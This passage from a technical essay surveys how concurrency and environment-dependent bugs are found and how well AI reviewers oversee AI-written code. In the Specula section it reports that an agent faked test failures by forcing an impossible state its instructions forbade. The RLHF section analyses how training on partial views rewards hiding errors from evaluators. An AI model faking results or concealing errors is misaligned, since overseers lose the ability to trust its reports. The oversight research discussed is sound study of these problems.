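The detector keeps track of this with vector clocks. Each thread has a clock, which is a list containing one counter for every thread. With two threads, A starts at [1, 0] and B at [0, 1], and the detector follows these rules:

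1. When a thread releases a lock, the detector copies the thread's clock to the lock, then adds one to the thread's own counter.
2. When a thread takes a lock, the detector compares the thread's clock with the lock's and keeps the higher value of each counter.
3. When a thread writes to a variable, the detector stores the thread's name and its own counter. The next thread to use the variable needs a counter for the first thread that is at least as high. If its counter is lower, the detector reports a race.

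Without a lock, A updates the order count when its own counter is 1, and B updates it while B's clock is still [0, 1]. B's counter for A is 0, which is less than 1, so the detector reports a race. It would do so even if A had finished a second earlier and the count was correct.

With a lock, the same two updates go like this:

| Step | A's clock | B's clock | Lock's clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes the lock and updates the count | [1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |
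| A releases the lock | [2, 0] | [0, 1] | [1, 0] |
| B takes the lock | [2, 0] | [1, 1] | [1, 0] |
| B updates the count | [2, 0] | [1, 1] | [1, 0] |

B's counter for A is now 1, which matches A's stored value, so there is no race.

The detector can miss a race, depending on the order in which the threads run. Suppose thread A updates the count without a lock and then takes a lock to write to a log file. If thread B takes the log lock next and then updates the count, the detector treats A's update as ordered before B's and reports nothing. If B had gone first, the detector would have reported the race.

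The detector misses other faults on every run. It can't check code that the test never runs. It also covers only one running program, so it wouldn't detect two copies of the shop's scheduler sending the same e-mail. It misses atomicity violations too, such as the shop locking the read and the write of its count separately, because the clocks put every access in order. Li and colleagues point out that many concurrency bugs are of this kind and involve no data race.

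Watching every memory access is slow. ThreadSanitizer, a common data race detector for C and C++, typically makes a program 5 to 15 times slower, according to its documentation, so teams mostly use it in testing.

### Choosing the interleaving

Unlike a race detector, which observes whichever interleaving occurs, a controlled scheduler chooses the interleaving. It pauses every thread at important operations and lets a single thread continue. It can also save its choices so that a programmer can repeat a failing run.

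A scheduler that picks the next thread at random can easily miss a fault. If the fault appears only when one thread takes 22 steps before another takes its first, a scheduler that chooses between the two with equal probability before each step will expose it about once in four million runs.

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) describes a method called PCT that makes far fewer random choices. PCT relies on a bug's depth, *d*, the smallest number of ordering conditions that will trigger the bug. If a program fails whenever one thread reads a value before another sets it, the bug has depth 1. The shop's warehouse deadlock has depth 2, because the kettle thread must lock Leeds before the toaster thread tries to, and the toaster thread must lock York before the kettle thread tries to.

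PCT works as follows for *n* threads and *k* steps:

1. It gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something.
2. It picks *d* − 1 of the *k* steps at random. When the program reaches one of them, the thread that is running drops below all the starting priorities.

In the warehouse example, the deadlock occurs if the kettle thread loses its priority just after locking Leeds, because the toaster thread then runs and locks York.

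Each priority change has at least a 1 in *k* chance of landing on the right step, and the right thread has at least a 1 in *n* chance of starting with the lowest priority. A single run therefore finds the bug with probability at least 1/(*n* × *k*^(*d*−1)). Burckhardt and colleagues prove that this holds even for programs with locks and branches.

With four threads, 1,000 steps and a bug of depth 2, the chance of finding the bug is at least 1 in 4,000 per run. The chance of missing it in *N* runs is at most (1 − 1/4,000)^*N*, which falls to 5% after about 12,000 runs. At a hundredth of a second per run, that takes two minutes. A bug of depth 3 could need 12 million runs, or about 33 hours.

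These are worst cases, and PCT often does better because a program can usually reach the same bug in several ways. But the guarantee holds only if the test's input can trigger the bug. It also requires sequential consistency, so it doesn't cover failures that occur only when a processor reorders memory accesses.

### Checking a model of the system

Trying interleavings of the real code can be impractical for a system spread over many machines, so engineers may instead write a simplified model in a language such as TLA+. The model lists the system's variables, the steps that can change them, and rules that must hold in every state. For the shop, one rule might be that no order has two payments. A model checker explores every state the model can reach, or as many as time allows. If a state breaks a rule, the checker prints the steps that led there.

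The number of states can be enormous. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports 393 million distinct states for one part of the blockchain software CometBFT. Engineers therefore have to leave details out of the model, and the checker can't find a fault that depends on one of them. If the shop's model leaves out slow replies from the card company, the checker can't find the case where a payment times out and goes through twice. The checker also can't detect a violation of a rule that nobody wrote down.

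### Making a failure repeatable

In deterministic simulation, the shop's engineers would run the checkout service, the database and a fake card company inside one program, with a simulated clock and network. A single number, the seed, determines every random choice, such as which message arrives late and which server crashes. If seed 48,213 produces a double payment, running the same code with that seed will reproduce it every time.

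The simulated clock can also skip ahead, so a session can sit idle for a simulated hour in a few milliseconds. This would have helped with Anthropic's caching bug. However, engineers have to design the system so that nothing bypasses the simulator. The FoundationDB database's developers did this from the start, but it's hard to do for an existing system. Simulation also won't reveal a faulty processor or a real card company that behaves differently from the simulated one.

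Record and replay tools reproduce a real run of a program. One such tool, *rr*, a debugger originally from Mozilla, saves what enters the program from outside, including the results of its requests to the operating system. According to *Get Experience from Practice* (2025), *rr* also uses the processor's counters to track timing and runs one thread at a time. The program's own calculations come out the same on each replay, so *rr* doesn't need to save them.

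A replay lets a reviewer examine details of a failure that nobody thought to log. *OmniLink* (2026) uses *rr* this way when a concurrent program breaks its specification. The researchers can pause the replay at the exact operation that went wrong and read the unlogged values. This worked on all the systems they tested, except for effects of relaxed memory models, which *rr* doesn't reproduce.

A reviewer can also work backwards from the failure, which *LLM as an Execution Estimator* (2025) calls time-travelling debugging. *DebugHarness* (2026) gives a repair agent the debugger *rr* so that it can step back from a crash to when the program first damaged its memory. The damage may have happened long before the crash, in code that doesn't appear in the error message.

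A recording would have helped Pinto's agent, which once had to release new code only to see what held a lock. But the recorder has to be running when the failure occurs. A recorder that runs one thread at a time slows a busy server and may prevent the interleaving that causes the fault. A recording of one program also leaves out what happened inside other programs, and a recording of the shop's checkout would contain customers' addresses and card details.

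### What a small release can miss

Staged release can miss rare faults because its first stages are small. If a fault affects one request in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 requests has about a 90% chance of missing it ((1 − 1/100,000)^10,000). The trial would need roughly 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

Someone also has to notice that failure. Suppose one request in 1,000 already fails for other reasons, such as bad connections. Among 300,000 requests, the team would expect about 300 ordinary failures, give or take 17, and the new fault would add three. The trial would need about 40 million requests for the extra failures to be twice the normal variation. If the shop handles a million requests a day, that takes 40 days even if every customer gets the new version.

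More traffic doesn't help if the trial never meets the conditions that trigger the fault, as happened with the Microsoft 365 update.

### Giving agents a debugger

Most experiments on tools for language models use ordinary debuggers, which pause a program at a chosen line and show its variables. *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early environment for testing whether models can use Python's debugger, pdb. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to pdb in debug-gym lowered repair rates for GPT-4o but raised them for models that reason before answering, such as o3-mini.

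In *Debug2Fix*, Garg and Huang (2026) tested agents on 186 bugs in Java projects. They first gave the agent direct access to a debugger, then gave it a subagent, a second copy of the model that operates the debugger and answers questions such as "What is the value of this variable here?" In the last set-up, the agent couldn't edit any file until it had consulted the subagent.

| Set-up | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
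|---|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 60.2% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Direct access to the debugger | 60.8% | 70.4% | 64.5% |
| Optional subagent | 64.0% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Compulsory subagent | 73.1% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

Sonnet fell to 64.5% even though it fixed 14 of the only 17 bugs on which it used the debugger, compared with 11 of the same bugs when it had no debugger. The loss therefore came from bugs on which it never used the new tools. Perhaps the longer list of tools interfered with its work.

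The compulsory subagent gave much larger gains, but GPT-5 used nearly three times as many tokens with it as without a debugger, so some of that model's improvement may have come from the extra computation. That explanation is less plausible for Sonnet, which gained almost ten points with about 13% more tokens. Each set-up ran only once, and Garg and Huang work for Microsoft, which sells coding agents, so an independent repeat would be useful.

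Access to a debugger didn't always lead to a repair. In 18 of 50 failed attempts by GPT-5, the debugger couldn't start, usually because the project didn't build. In another 17, the subagent answered the question correctly, but the main agent still wrote a wrong or incomplete fix.

*Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) compares agents given a shell, in which they could run any command, with agents given the Python debugger pdb instead. It tests two open-weight models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with three runs of each combination of model and tool.

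| Tools | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Debugger | 49.6% | 40.3% |
| Both | 58.1% | 57.9% |

In early trials, the agents with a debugger often edited the code without inspecting the running program, then alternated between failing tests and more blind edits. Magnuson and colleagues adopted Garg and Huang's rule and blocked editing until the agent had used the debugger.

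A single run of each agent suggested that agents with the debugger could solve some bugs that agents with the shell couldn't. Most of that difference disappeared with repeated runs. Two attempts with the shell solved 62.7% of the tasks for Nemotron and 64.7% for GPT-OSS, counting a task as solved if either attempt worked. One attempt with the shell plus one with the debugger solved about 60% for both models. This is a good reason to be careful with other studies that run each agent once.

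Stronger models may need even less help with simple bugs. Daxerer and colleagues planted 610 one-line faults in short Python programs, then rewrote the programs to make them harder to recognise and follow. Three models located 96.7 to 99.9% of the faults in the rewritten versions from the source code alone. Encouraging them to use a debugger raised accuracy by at most 2.1 points and multiplied token use by 15 to 27. When the debugger was optional, they used it in no more than 6.2% of runs. Two of the three usually wrote a short script to run the program instead, which gave most of the same benefit with fewer tokens.

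Another approach is to run the program first and add a trace to the prompt, listing the steps the program took and the values it produced. In *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (2025), GPT-4 did better on two of three datasets with traces than with prompts that contained only the error. Traces didn't consistently help GPT-3.5. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed and notes that more complex traces have brought smaller gains.

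These studies mostly concern logic errors that a good reader can find in the source. Magnuson and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may include too few failures that depend on a program's state. We can therefore infer little from the small gains about races, where a reader may need to see a particular interleaving.

### Giving agents a scheduler or a model checker

*REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) tests tools on concurrency faults. Its system, also called REINS, first runs the program and lists which threads access which variables. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads this list and the relevant code, guesses how a fault might occur, and writes a short plan of the events that must happen and their order. A controlled scheduler tries to follow the plan and makes all other choices at random.

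REINS found a previously unknown fault this way in SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. SpiderMonkey keeps a list of blocks of compiled code and a flag that records whether the list contains anything:

1. The main thread removes the last block and works out that the list is empty.
2. Before the main thread clears the flag, a worker thread adds a new block and sets the flag.
3. The main thread clears the flag, although the list now contains a block.
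4. The worker tries to read memory outside the permitted range. Because the flag is clear, SpiderMonkey skips its safety check and crashes.

The agent's first plan put steps 2 and 3 in the right order, but the program finished normally because the worker had added another block and corrected the flag before anything went wrong. The agent then required the worker to be in the middle of reading memory when the main thread cleared the flag, and the program crashed. The developers have since fixed this fault and two others that REINS found in SpiderMonkey.

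REINS found 769 of 1,500 faults planted in 75 test programs, running for up to five hours per program. The best conventional scheduler found 731, purely random scheduling found 439, and PCT found 413 or 489, depending on its settings. Each tool ran only once, so REINS's lead over the best conventional scheduler could be due to chance. REINS also did worse on some programs, especially where a fault appeared only when a variable reached a rare value.

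Zhang and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time in trials on five versions of the video encoder x264, which had 100 planted faults in total.

| Set-up | Faults found |
|---|---|
| REINS | 68 |
| No source code or static analysis when forming guesses | 56 |
| An ordinary agent with the scheduler | 46 |
| No observation of a run before forming guesses | 41 |
| Random scheduling | 30 |

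The agent found 27 more faults when it observed a run first. Without that step, it often based its plans on code that the test never reached. But x264 was one of the programs on which REINS did best, so the difference may be smaller on others. The comparison also doesn't measure the gain over reading the code alone, because every agent in the table could test its guesses with the scheduler.

Cheng and colleagues built Specula, a system that gives agents a model checker. The agents write a TLA+ model of the software and the rules it should obey. Specula compares the model with recordings of real runs, sends the model back for repair if they don't match, and tries to reproduce every suspected fault in the real code. Cheng and colleagues compared Specula with two simpler agents on five systems, using Claude Opus 4.8 throughout.

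| Agent | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 2 | 5 |
| Coding agent with the official TLA+ tools | 3 | 2 |
| Specula | 62 | 0 |

The official tools, which include a model checker, helped the agent find only one more fault. Both simpler agents also wrote models, but these often left out the behaviour that mattered. However, Specula cost about 5 to 37 times as much to run as the ordinary agent, which might have found more faults with the same budget.

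Specula found 249 faults in 48 systems. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 of them, and developers have so far confirmed 68. One was a deadlock that had been in part of the GNU compiler's software for at least five years. It occurs only when a thread wakes for an unusual reason, which ordinary tests rarely cause.

Weaker models used the same tools much less effectively. On the five systems in the table, Specula found 10 faults with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with Haiku 4.5. With Sonnet, 39 false alarms reached the stage where Specula tries to reproduce suspected faults. The agent rejected 33, but for the other six it faked a failure by putting the running system directly into an impossible state, which its instructions forbade.

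### Who is doing the detecting?

These results partly support the view that the tools detect the faults and the language model only reads the output. A race detector reports the two conflicting accesses with or without a language model, and the best conventional scheduler performed nearly as well as REINS without one. On smaller programs, REINS found about as many faults as the tools it was compared with but took 100 to 1,000 times as long. If a conventional tool can already run on a project's tests, the project should probably use it before paying for an agent.

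But a tool can check only what someone gives it to run. The official TLA+ tools could explore any model the agent wrote, but the agent's models left out the faults. Farrag's coding agent could run Python but almost never ran the program it was reviewing. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real web applications, the best of 15 agents passed 59.0% of tasks when it had to find the bugs itself. When the researchers gave five agents a detailed description of each bug, all five passed about 96%. The descriptions may also have made the repairs easier, but finding the failures was clearly a large part of the work.

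People made some of those choices for the successful agents. Garg and Huang decided that the agent must investigate before editing, and Specula comes with about 5,500 lines of instructions. The language model still contributed a lot, since Opus 4.8 found 62 faults with the same instructions and Haiku 4.5 found none. The agents also found about a fifth of Specula's 249 faults without the checker, while they were still reading the code and writing the model for it to check.

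A simulator could reproduce the shop's double payment in seconds, but again only if the engineer or the agent chooses to simulate the card company taking three seconds to respond.

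## Using AI to oversee AI-written systems

Suppose one language model writes the online shop's checkout function, another reviews it, and no engineer reads the code closely. The second model then provides most of the oversight, which means checking the first model's code well enough to catch and correct errors. A model could in principle hide a fault on purpose, but unintentional mistakes are enough to make this arrangement risky.

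### What a high detection rate leaves behind

Suppose AI-written changes at a large company contain 1,000 faults in a year. Of these, 800 can be found from the source code alone, and the AI reviewer catches 90% of them. The other 200 depend on information the reviewer doesn't have, such as a timeout or the number of running copies, and it catches 20% of them, mostly by guessing.

| | Faults | Caught | Missed |
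|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the source code | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| Hidden outside it | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 760 | 240 |

The reviewer catches 76% of all faults. It misses one in ten visible faults and four in five hidden ones, so two thirds of the faults it misses are hidden. An engineer who hears only the 76% figure might assume that any given fault has about a one in four chance of escaping. On a test with only visible faults, the same reviewer would score 90%.

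The reviewer's approval is therefore good evidence that a change has no visible fault, but poor evidence that it has no hidden one. Suppose the 1,000 faults are spread across 10,000 changes, at most one per change, and the reviewer raises no false alarms. Before the review, a change has an 8% chance of containing a visible fault and a 2% chance of containing a hidden one. Among the 9,240 changes that the reviewer approves, those chances fall to about 0.9% and 1.7%.

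A more capable reviewer increases the imbalance. If it caught 99% of the visible faults but still only 20% of the hidden ones, it would miss 168 faults, 95% of them hidden. Even catching every visible fault would prevent only 80 more escapes than the original reviewer does. The company could prevent just as many by raising the detection rate for hidden faults from 20% to 60%, perhaps by giving the reviewer the deployment files.

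AI also lets companies write more code. If the number of faults doubled to 2,000 in the same proportions, a reviewer that caught every visible fault would still miss 320, compared with 240 before.

These numbers are invented, and they count faults without measuring how much harm each one does. But the same selection affects real data. Microsoft's incident reports describe faults that got past review and testing, so a large share of configuration and infrastructure faults doesn't show that engineers make most of their mistakes there. The share may be large partly because other mistakes are easier to catch before release.

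### Outages linked to AI-written code

A 2026 survey gives a rough idea of how often companies think AI-written code causes problems in production. Undo, which sells debugging tools, questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *AI code causes real world production outages* that 81% reported an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. More than nine in ten had seen serious defects, badly optimised code or faults missed by tests reach production.

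The 81% is less alarming than it looks, because a company counted if just one of its incidents in six months was linked to AI, and a large company may have many incidents in that time. If a company had 20 incidents and each had an 8% chance of being linked to AI, there would be an 81% chance that at least one was. A link also doesn't prove that AI caused the incident, and the survey doesn't compare AI-written code with code that people wrote. If AI now writes most of a company's code, we would expect AI-written code to be involved in most of its incidents, even if that code were better than the code it replaced.

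The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it, and 93% said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an incident. Undo sells tools for understanding and diagnosing programs, so it has a commercial interest in both findings. The published figures don't separate faults that a reviewer could have seen in the source from those that depended on the environment.

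### When the author and reviewer make the same mistake

The probability that a fault gets through review is:

P(escape) = P(fault) × P(miss | fault)

Here P(fault) is the chance that the author makes a mistake, and P(miss | fault) is the chance that the reviewer misses a mistake *of the kind this author makes*. The reviewer's average miss rate on a benchmark can be a poor estimate of P(miss | fault), because the author's mistakes aren't a random sample of all possible mistakes, and the reviewer may be unusually bad at finding them.

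The checkout function retries a payment after two seconds. If its author assumed that the card company always answers within that time, an AI reviewer that makes the same assumption has no reason to flag the retry. The reviewer might miss 20% of the bugs in a benchmark but close to 100% of faults like this one.

Two models' errors can also coincide when the models have nothing in common, because some tasks are hard for both. Suppose half of the shop's changes are simple. The author gets 2% of these wrong, and the reviewer misses 10% of the faults in them. The other half involve outside services, where the author gets 18% wrong and the reviewer misses 70% of the faults. The author's average error rate is 10% and the reviewer's average miss rate is 40%, so multiplying the averages gives an estimate that 4% of changes will have a fault that the reviewer misses. The true figure is 6.4%, because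 most of the faults are in the changes that the reviewer is worst at checking.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that pairing two models from one family is worse still, because they share an architecture, training data and training rewards. The chance that both miss a fault then approaches the chance that a single model misses it. That would be true if their errors were almost identical. Measurements suggest that models' errors are considerably more alike than chance would predict, but not identical.

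### How alike the errors are

Most measurements of how often models make the same mistakes come from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of the excess may arise because one wrong answer is more tempting than the others, which would affect people too.

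Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger, after the researchers controlled for accuracy and other characteristics. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A team that uses an AI reviewer from a different developer may therefore get less independence than it expects.

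Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for how much probability each model gave to each answer.

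Across 130 models, κ was higher among the more capable ones. Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that erred in similar ways, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, though the Llama model had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%.

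That is worrying for oversight, but errors can become more alike and still do less damage if they also become rarer. Two models that each get 30% of tasks wrong, independently, will both be wrong on 9% of them. If their successors each get only 10% wrong, but half of each model's errors are on tasks the other also gets wrong, both will be wrong on 5%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. These studies also used models from early 2025 or before, and they show a correlation between capability and similarity without explaining it.

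### Shared errors in code

Two studies measured whether AI-written programs fail on the same inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 mostly small or older models write programs for 224 contest problems, then combined the programs by majority vote so that one wrong answer wouldn't matter if most of the others were right. With five programs, average reliability rose from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the gain was only about a quarter of what was possible. The programs failed together most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

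In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program. The programmers' versions often failed on the same inputs. This time coding agents wrote 48 versions that passed an initial test, and the researchers ran each on a million random inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

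Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, their programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are nearly in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different programming language or a model from a different developer didn't reliably prevent the mistake.

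Majority voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one bad version accounted for more than half of all the failures, and two better versions can easily outvote it. Voting doesn't help when two of the three versions share a mistake, and the worst trios failed on 419 inputs.

Both studies tested writing code, but it may be easier to notice a mistake in someone else's program than to avoid making it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewing. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's without running them. The reviewer had to return either the original program or a corrected one.

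| Author | Reviewer | Faulty drafts | Repaired | Left faulty | Good drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 33 | 26 | 21% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 36% | 6 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 70% | 13 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 70% | 3 |

Opus 4.7 left 21% of GPT-5.5's faulty drafts unrepaired and 70% of its own. Predicting its performance on its own work from the 21% figure would have meant expecting about two of its ten faulty drafts to remain unrepaired, but seven did. Shared blind spots alone can't explain this, because GPT-5.5 repaired no more of those ten drafts than Opus 4.7 did. The problems Opus 4.7 got wrong were probably just harder. Ten drafts are also a very small sample, and at least one of Opus 4.7's 26 repairs to GPT-5.5's drafts only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test from reading the program.

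When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus 4.7's drafts, the share that passed fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. So review by another developer's model can make code worse, at least when the reviewer is weaker at programming and has to rewrite any code it flags as doubtful. A reviewer that only comments would probably break fewer good programs.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 faults in 30 texts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the texts were Python code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the faults, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The scoring program also compared each finding with a description in Korean, and many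 of Claude's reviews were in English, which may have lowered Claude's score. Whichever model was better, no type of reviewer found faults concerning missing context more than 31% of the time, and most found them less than 20% of the time.

None of these experiments gave one reviewer evidence that another lacked. For the shop's double payment, extra evidence would probably help more than a different model. A model that reads only the source code can't tell a working deployment from a failing one, but even the model that wrote the code might notice the fault if it saw a chart of the card company's response times. There seems to be no published comparison of same-model and mixed-model review on faults that depend on the environment.

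### OpenAI's critic models

AI code review is also a test case for a broader research problem called scalable oversight, which is how to help people judge AI output that they would struggle to judge alone. An influential early attempt came from OpenAI. In McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the researchers describe CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that they trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. The training used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. It worked as follows:

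1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs and wrote down what each bug was.
2. They compared several critiques of the edited code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention.
3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' ratings, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.
4. In use, a search program picked the best of 28 possible critiques, with a setting that traded a longer list of problems against more false alarms.

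CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it. On bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported more problems that did not exist. Contractors who edited its critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

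The researchers also tried the critic on answers, mostly not code, that an earlier contractor had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem and a person checked it, 24% of the answers deserved a substantially lower rating. A second contractor working without a critique found problems that serious in 6% of the answers rated flawless. The comparison slightly favours the critic, because its flags determined which answers people rechecked.

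CriticGPT is old by late 2026 standards and worked on short pieces of code with no repository, but its training method still matters. Every inserted bug was an edit to the code the critic saw, so training rewarded the critic for finding faults visible in that code. Researchers could extend the method by having contractors shorten a timeout or start a second copy of a program, then giving the critic the configuration and telemetry as well as the code.

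### Training on what the evaluator can see

A reviewer's ratings can also be used to train the model that writes the code. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the effects of RLHF when the person giving feedback sees only part of what happened.

In one example, an AI agent tries to install software, and the evaluator sees only the log. The agent can install the software normally, which leaves any error in the log. It can also add a command that hides errors, or skip the installation. A successful installation looks the same in the log with or without the hiding command. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether it failed with its error hidden or the agent never tried.

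Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points to the user, skipping it is worth 0, a failure with an error message is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user finds out later. The installation works half the time. An evaluator who sees no message thinks a hidden failure and a skipped installation are equally likely, and so gives that log a score of −3, the average of −6 and 0.

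| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |

Showing errors is best for the user. With these values, though, training on the evaluator's choices favours hiding them unless the evaluator thinks a missing message has more than a two in three chance of meaning a hidden failure.

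Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let *J* be the true average value of an agent's behaviour and *J*_obs the average value the evaluator assigns to it. The difference *J*_obs − *J* equals the average amount by which the evaluator overrates what the agent did, minus the average amount by which it underrates it. Suppose no behaviour both looks best and is best. Then the behaviour that looks best has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the behaviour that is best, so its *J*_obs − *J* is larger. The evaluator must therefore overrate it more on average, underrate it less, or both.

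The researchers use "deceptive inflation" for behavior that makes the evaluator overrate the agent's work more, such as hiding errors. The term describes an effect on the evaluator's beliefs, whether or not the agent intends it. They use "overjustification" for behavior that makes the evaluator underrate the work less but leaves the user worse off. For example, if the evaluator doubts that a silent installation happened, the agent may learn to print a long log that the user would rather not read.

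The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The evaluator usually prefers whatever looks more valuable, and does so more reliably as the difference grows.
- Training has unlimited comparisons to learn from and finds the behaviour that scores best.
- The same events always produce the same log.
- The evaluator's beliefs about what a log means don't change as training changes the agent.

A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaved could avoid the problem by estimating the hidden failures. The theorem also doesn't show how often behaviour looks good without being good, or how much harm results.

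It concerns training, so it doesn't apply directly to a shop that uses a finished model to review code. It would be relevant if a developer trained a coding model on approvals from human or AI reviewers who never saw the code run. A checkout function that discards a timeout error without logging it can look tidier than one that reports the error, and training could reward the tidier version even if nobody intended that.

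RLHF sometimes works better when the training process is told what the evaluator couldn't see. In four toy experiments, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the developer cannot learn from any number of comparisons how the user values those two cases separately. Either the evaluator has to see more or the developer has to assume an answer.

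### Stronger models, more access or human experts

People who accept all of this can still disagree about what a company should do next. Optimists about stronger models can point out that larger versions of OpenAI's critic missed fewer bugs, and that Claude Opus 4.7 found Anthropic's caching bug when Opus 4.6, given the same repositories, didn't. A stronger model can also make up for some missing evidence. For example, it might ask how many copies of the scheduler will run, or rewrite the code so that the number doesn't matter. But asking helps only if somebody answers, and current models often give a verdict when they should ask a question.

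Some faults cannot be settled by reasoning about the source alone, which is the basic argument for giving AI reviewers access to logs and live systems. In Pinto's study of eight production incidents, lack of access held the agent back more than poor reasoning did, though the study covers only one system. Xiang and colleagues also think their reviewers would probably have done better if they could run the code. But agents with such access have often ignored or misread the decisive evidence. Even if the shop gave its reviewer all the response times the card company had recorded, the reviewer might never compare them with the timeout.

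Others would keep a human expert in charge of judging the evidence. An engineer may know something nobody wrote down, such as that the warehouse uploads its whole stock list every Saturday at noon. People also have to decide what counts as a fault when the requirements are vague. OpenAI's results give some support to combining people with models, since contractors removed many of the critic's false claims. But people working alone missed more of the inserted bugs than the critic did.

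Experts also have limited time. If an expert spent ten minutes on each of the 9,240 changes that the AI reviewer approved in the earlier example, looking for the 240 faults would take 1,540 hours, or most of a working year. An expert who reads only the reviewer's summary is in much the same position as the evaluator who sees only the log. Expert judgement adds most when the expert can look at the raw evidence, and it takes the least time when the reviewer picks out the few changes whose safety depends on a fact it couldn't check. The reviewer must be good enough to identify those missing facts, so the case for human experts also depends partly on stronger models.

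The disagreement matters most when a company is deciding where to spend money. In the earlier example, a stronger model that caught 99% of visible faults would prevent 72 escapes, while access that raised detection of hidden faults to 60% would prevent 80. A company whose faults were 95% visible would benefit far more from the stronger model. Few companies know what proportion of their faults are visible, but they could estimate it by recording, after each incident, what a reviewer would have needed to see to catch the fault.

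### What production access costs

Giving a reviewer or a debugging agent access to a live system creates privacy risks. The shop's logs and database contain names, addresses and details of what people bought. If an outside company runs the model, that information leaves the shop's control. Even a model on the shop's own machines may copy a customer's address into a review comment that hundreds of employees can read. In 2025, privacy rules that guard against this kind of exposure kept Anthropic's engineers from examining many of the conversations in which Claude had failed, which made the failures harder to investigate.

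The risk depends on the question that the model needs to answer.

| What the model needs to know | Evidence that would answer it | What that evidence exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Could the scheduler send every e-mail twice? | The number of running copies | Almost nothing |
| Is the card timeout too short? | The spread of response times | Very little |
| Which programs are blocking each other? | The database's deadlock report | Possibly customer data inside the queries |
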